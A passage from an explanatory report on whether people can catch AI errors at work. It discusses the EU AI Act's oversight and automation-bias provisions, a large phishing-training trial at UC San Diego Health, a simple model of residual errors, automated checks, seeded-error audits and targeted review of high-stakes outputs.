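The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition doesn't mention checking output. According to interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, the European Commission's guidance prescribes no curriculum, assessment or certification. An employer could therefore run a course without collecting any of the four kinds of evidence described in the opening section, not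 even quiz results. Before the amendment, the Commission did warn that just asking staff to read a system's instructions "might be ineffective and insufficient" (European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*). The Commission now has to publish practical examples of how to comply.

### Article 14: awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must, among other things, be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of possible automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

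The Digital Omnibus delayed Article 14 without changing its text. The article was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by EU product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. A maker that has already put a model of a system on the market by the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

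Knowing about automation bias is different from detecting errors. A recruiter can know that people over-rely on rankings and still read only the top ten applications. NASA's student crews still followed many wrong directives just after hearing about over-reliance.

Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers be able to monitor the system to detect and address anomalies, and a regulator could argue that people who miss most errors are not overseeing it "effectively". But while Article 15 requires makers to declare how accurate a system is, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many of its errors the overseers catch. A technical standard could add such a requirement. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, listed the European standard on human oversight as still under development.

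Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. They also think the Act's focus on the makers of AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An overseer who knows about the bias may still have too many cases to check each one carefully.

### A phishing trial with 19,789 employees

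Many employers already train all their staff to watch for phishing emails, which trick people into clicking harmful links or giving away passwords. UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, tested such training in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results.

The organisation sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten different emails. It randomly assigned each person to one of five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a page that revealed the test and gave advice. In the control group, people who clicked saw an ordinary error message and did not learn that they had made a mistake.

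The table averages the click rates for the ten emails, giving each email equal weight.

| Page shown after a click | Average click rate | Training sessions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Error message only | 13.8% | – |
| General advice | 12.2% | 32.6% |
| General advice with questions to answer | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Advice about the email they had clicked | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| Advice about that email, with questions | 12.1% | 23.5% |

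On average, training cut the click rate by 1.7 percentage points. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimate that the odds of a click were 9.5% lower in the trained groups (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%). So the effect was probably real, but small compared with the differences between emails. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

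The four training formats produced nearly the same click rates. Among people sent the interactive pages, however, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had completed none. The people who completed one may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who completed a page of plain advice did no better than those who didn't. But finishing an interactive page meant answering every question, so careful people may have been more overrepresented among those who finished one than among those who finished a plain page.

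More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Anyone who hadn't yet clicked on a test email had received no training. Volunteers in laboratory studies often spent several minutes on the material, which may explain why those studies found larger benefits. Ho and colleagues also describe a field study by Lain and others in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for failing another test. The main benefit may therefore have come from being reminded, rather than from the lesson.

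UC San Diego Health also required everyone to take an annual security course. People who had just taken it clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it long before. Everyone compared had taken the course at some point, so the result could also mean that its benefit lasts all year. That is unlikely, since earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within four or five months.

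### From phishing to AI output

The employees at UC San Diego Health were in a similar position to people who use AI at work. They were busy with other things, most of their email was genuine, and the dangerous messages were designed to look like the rest. Their employer could show them a training page but couldn't make them read it. A company that gives its staff an online AI literacy course can expect the same difficulty. The French pupils who benefited from a two-hour workshop, by contrast, were in a classroom with a teacher.

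The training page also exposed people to a failure, because they learned immediately that they had been fooled. In Berlin, students who had seen one failure of their aid checked more thoroughly for the next two hours. At UC San Diego Health, the next test came about a month later, and the failure involved one of the many emails people received.

Other differences make the trial a poor predictor of how well AI training would work. A suspicious sender's address or link can reveal a phishing email, so teaching people to spot such signs has a chance of working. A wrong AI answer may contain no visible sign of the error, so the user has to find outside evidence. People can also ignore many suspicious emails with little consequence, but if they reject an AI's answer, they usually have to do the work themselves. On the other hand, attackers write phishing emails to deceive and can change them once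 people learn the signs. Most AI errors aren't deliberate, so lessons about where they occur may stay useful for longer.

Ho and colleagues did not report whether training also led people to ignore genuine emails, as warier AI users may reject right answers.

### What users add as a safety layer

Safety engineers often rely on several layers of protection, each of which should stop some of the errors that get past the others. With users as the last layer, the share of outputs that still contain an error is

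residual error = e × (1 − s × d)

where e is the AI's error rate, s the share of outputs that users check, and d the detection rate, here meaning the chance that a check finds an existing error. The formula assumes that users are equally likely to check right and wrong outputs and that they correct every error they find.

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and users check 60% of its outputs and catch half the errors in those. They then catch 30% of all errors, leaving 3.5% of outputs wrong. The table shows how different changes affect this figure.

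| | e | s | d | Outputs still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 50% | 3.50% |
| Users check more | 5% | 80% | 50% | 3.00% |
| Users check everything | 5% | 100% | 50% | 2.50% |
| Users check more skilfully | 5% | 60% | 75% | 2.75% |
| AI makes half as many errors | 2.5% | 60% | 50% | 1.75% |
| ...and users check half as often | 2.5% | 30% | 50% | 2.13% |
| ...or its errors are twice as hard to detect | 2.5% | 60% | 25% | 2.13% |
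| ...or both | 2.5% | 30% | 25% | 2.31% |

Halving the AI's error rate leaves fewer errors than persuading everyone to check everything. It still helps if users then check less and the errors the AI still makes are more fluent, but users then remove fewer than 0.2 errors from every 100 outputs (the last row), down from 1.5 at the starting point. An organisation that assumed users were still catching 30% of errors would expect 1.75% of outputs to be wrong, when the real figure would be about a third higher.

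A more accurate AI can leave more errors uncorrected if users who were very careful respond by checking less. Suppose the AI's error rate, e, is 5%, and users check 90% of outputs and detect 80% of the errors in those they check. Then 1.4% of all outputs remain wrong. If e is halved and users check half as often, 1.6% remain wrong.

In the phishing trial, training reduced the average click rate by about an eighth. Under the formula, an AI course that reduced the errors getting past users by the same proportion would lower the rate from 3.5% to about 3.1%. If the course matched the one-third reduction in wrong directives that NASA's student crews followed, the rate would fall to about 2.3%.

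### Context and blame

These averages understate what users can contribute if they catch errors that nothing else would. For example, a pharmacist may know that a patient stopped taking a medicine last week, although the record the AI read still lists it. A better model wouldn't help, because that information isn't in the record. Users can also refuse to act on an output that is about to cause harm. If they report the error, the developer may be able to fix it for everyone, a benefit that the formula leaves out.

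But a legal duty to oversee AI reduces errors only if it leads people to check more or check better. If overseers lack the time to check, as Feigh warns, the duty mainly gives their employer someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The EU requires that overseers have authority and support, which should make this less likely, though Article 26 doesn't specify how much time they need.

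Blame for a system's errors can fall on its users, as it did in the British Post Office scandal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The software wasn't AI, but officials believed it despite substantial evidence of errors.

Regulators can also consider a system's design, not only its user's conduct. American drivers are generally responsible for supervising Tesla's Autopilot. In the first fatal US crash involving the system, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. The US road safety regulator found that foreseeable misuse by drivers had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes, but also that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars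 for a software update that added more prominent alerts and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came without training and that drivers could ignore some of its safety features. The regulator opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

### Automated checks

Software can check every output without getting tired or falling behind. For example, UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month, and HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that even a filter with a 99.9% success rate could let through about 15,000 potentially malicious ones. If each reached one person, these would get about 2,060 clicks from untrained staff or 1,810 from trained staff at the trial's average click rates. A filter that let through half as many would cut the untrained staff's clicks to about 1,030.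 Real attacks may be more or less convincing than the tests, but that wouldn't change the comparison much.

Adding an automated check for AI output is most useful if it catches errors that users miss. Take 10,000 outputs with 500 errors, of which users alone would catch 150 and an automated check alone would catch 250:

- If users are as likely to catch the errors the software misses as any others, 175 errors remain.
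- If the software catches every error the users would have caught, 250 remain, and the users add nothing.
- If the two catch entirely different errors, only 100 remain.

Software may well catch obvious errors, such as citations to cases that do not exist, and leave users with those that take judgement or local knowledge to spot. Users would then catch a smaller share of the errors they see, even if they were as careful as before. They may also become less careful, as NASA's students did when they missed events that their monitoring aid failed to announce. Developers therefore need to test the software and its users together.

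False alarms are another problem. In the same example, a check that flagged 5% of the 9,500 correct outputs would raise 475 false alarms alongside its 250 real ones. Someone would have to deal with all 725 and might start dismissing them.

### Sampled audits with seeded errors

An audit checks a small sample of outputs thoroughly, so it catches few errors directly. If auditors examined 2% of outputs after users had finished with them and found every error left in that sample, the remaining error rate would fall only from 3.5% to 3.43%. An audit is more useful for finding out how well the other safeguards work.

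Seeding makes this less work because the auditors already know where the errors are. If users catch 30 of 100 seeded errors, their true rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 21% and 40%. This gives the employer a measured value for s × d instead of a guess based on course attendance. The employer can also compare teams, or see whether people have started checking less since the last upgrade.

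The phishing trial used seeded errors in this way, and it shows how easily an employer could misread the results. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook password email in June might see clicks fall from 31% to 2% even if employees had learned nothing. Seeded AI errors may vary just as much in how hard they are to spot, so auditors should randomly vary which errors each group receives. Staff may also resent being tricked. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and such an assurance may also encourage people to report mistakes.

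### Mandatory review of high-stakes outputs

An employer can also require careful review only where an error would do serious harm, instead of asking people to check everything. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are high-stakes, and an error in one of them does 20 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. The AI is wrong 5% of the time in both groups, and staff have time for 600 ordinary checks, each with a 50% chance of catching an error if there is one. If they spend all that time on the 100 high-stakes outputs, they can spend six times as long on each, which might raise the detection rate to 90%.

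| Per 1,000 outputs | Checks spread evenly | High-stakes outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes errors remaining | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Other errors remaining | 31.5 | 45 |
| Total harm, in units of one ordinary error | 101.5 | 55 |

The share of outputs that are wrong rises from 3.5% to 4.55%, but the harm falls by almost half. This works only if the employer can tell in advance which outputs matter. A rough cost estimate may seem unimportant until a colleague copies it into a contract, so the rule should also require a review when someone uses an output for a more serious purpose.

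Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. The two-person check goes further than the automation bias provision, which requires only that people be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output.

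The word "separately" matters because two reviewers who each catch half of the false matches will together miss a quarter if they work independently, but half if the second just follows the first. The system must also log who took part in the verification, so an investigator can find out who confirmed a match. The organisation would have to plant false matches to find out whether those reviewers would have noticed one.
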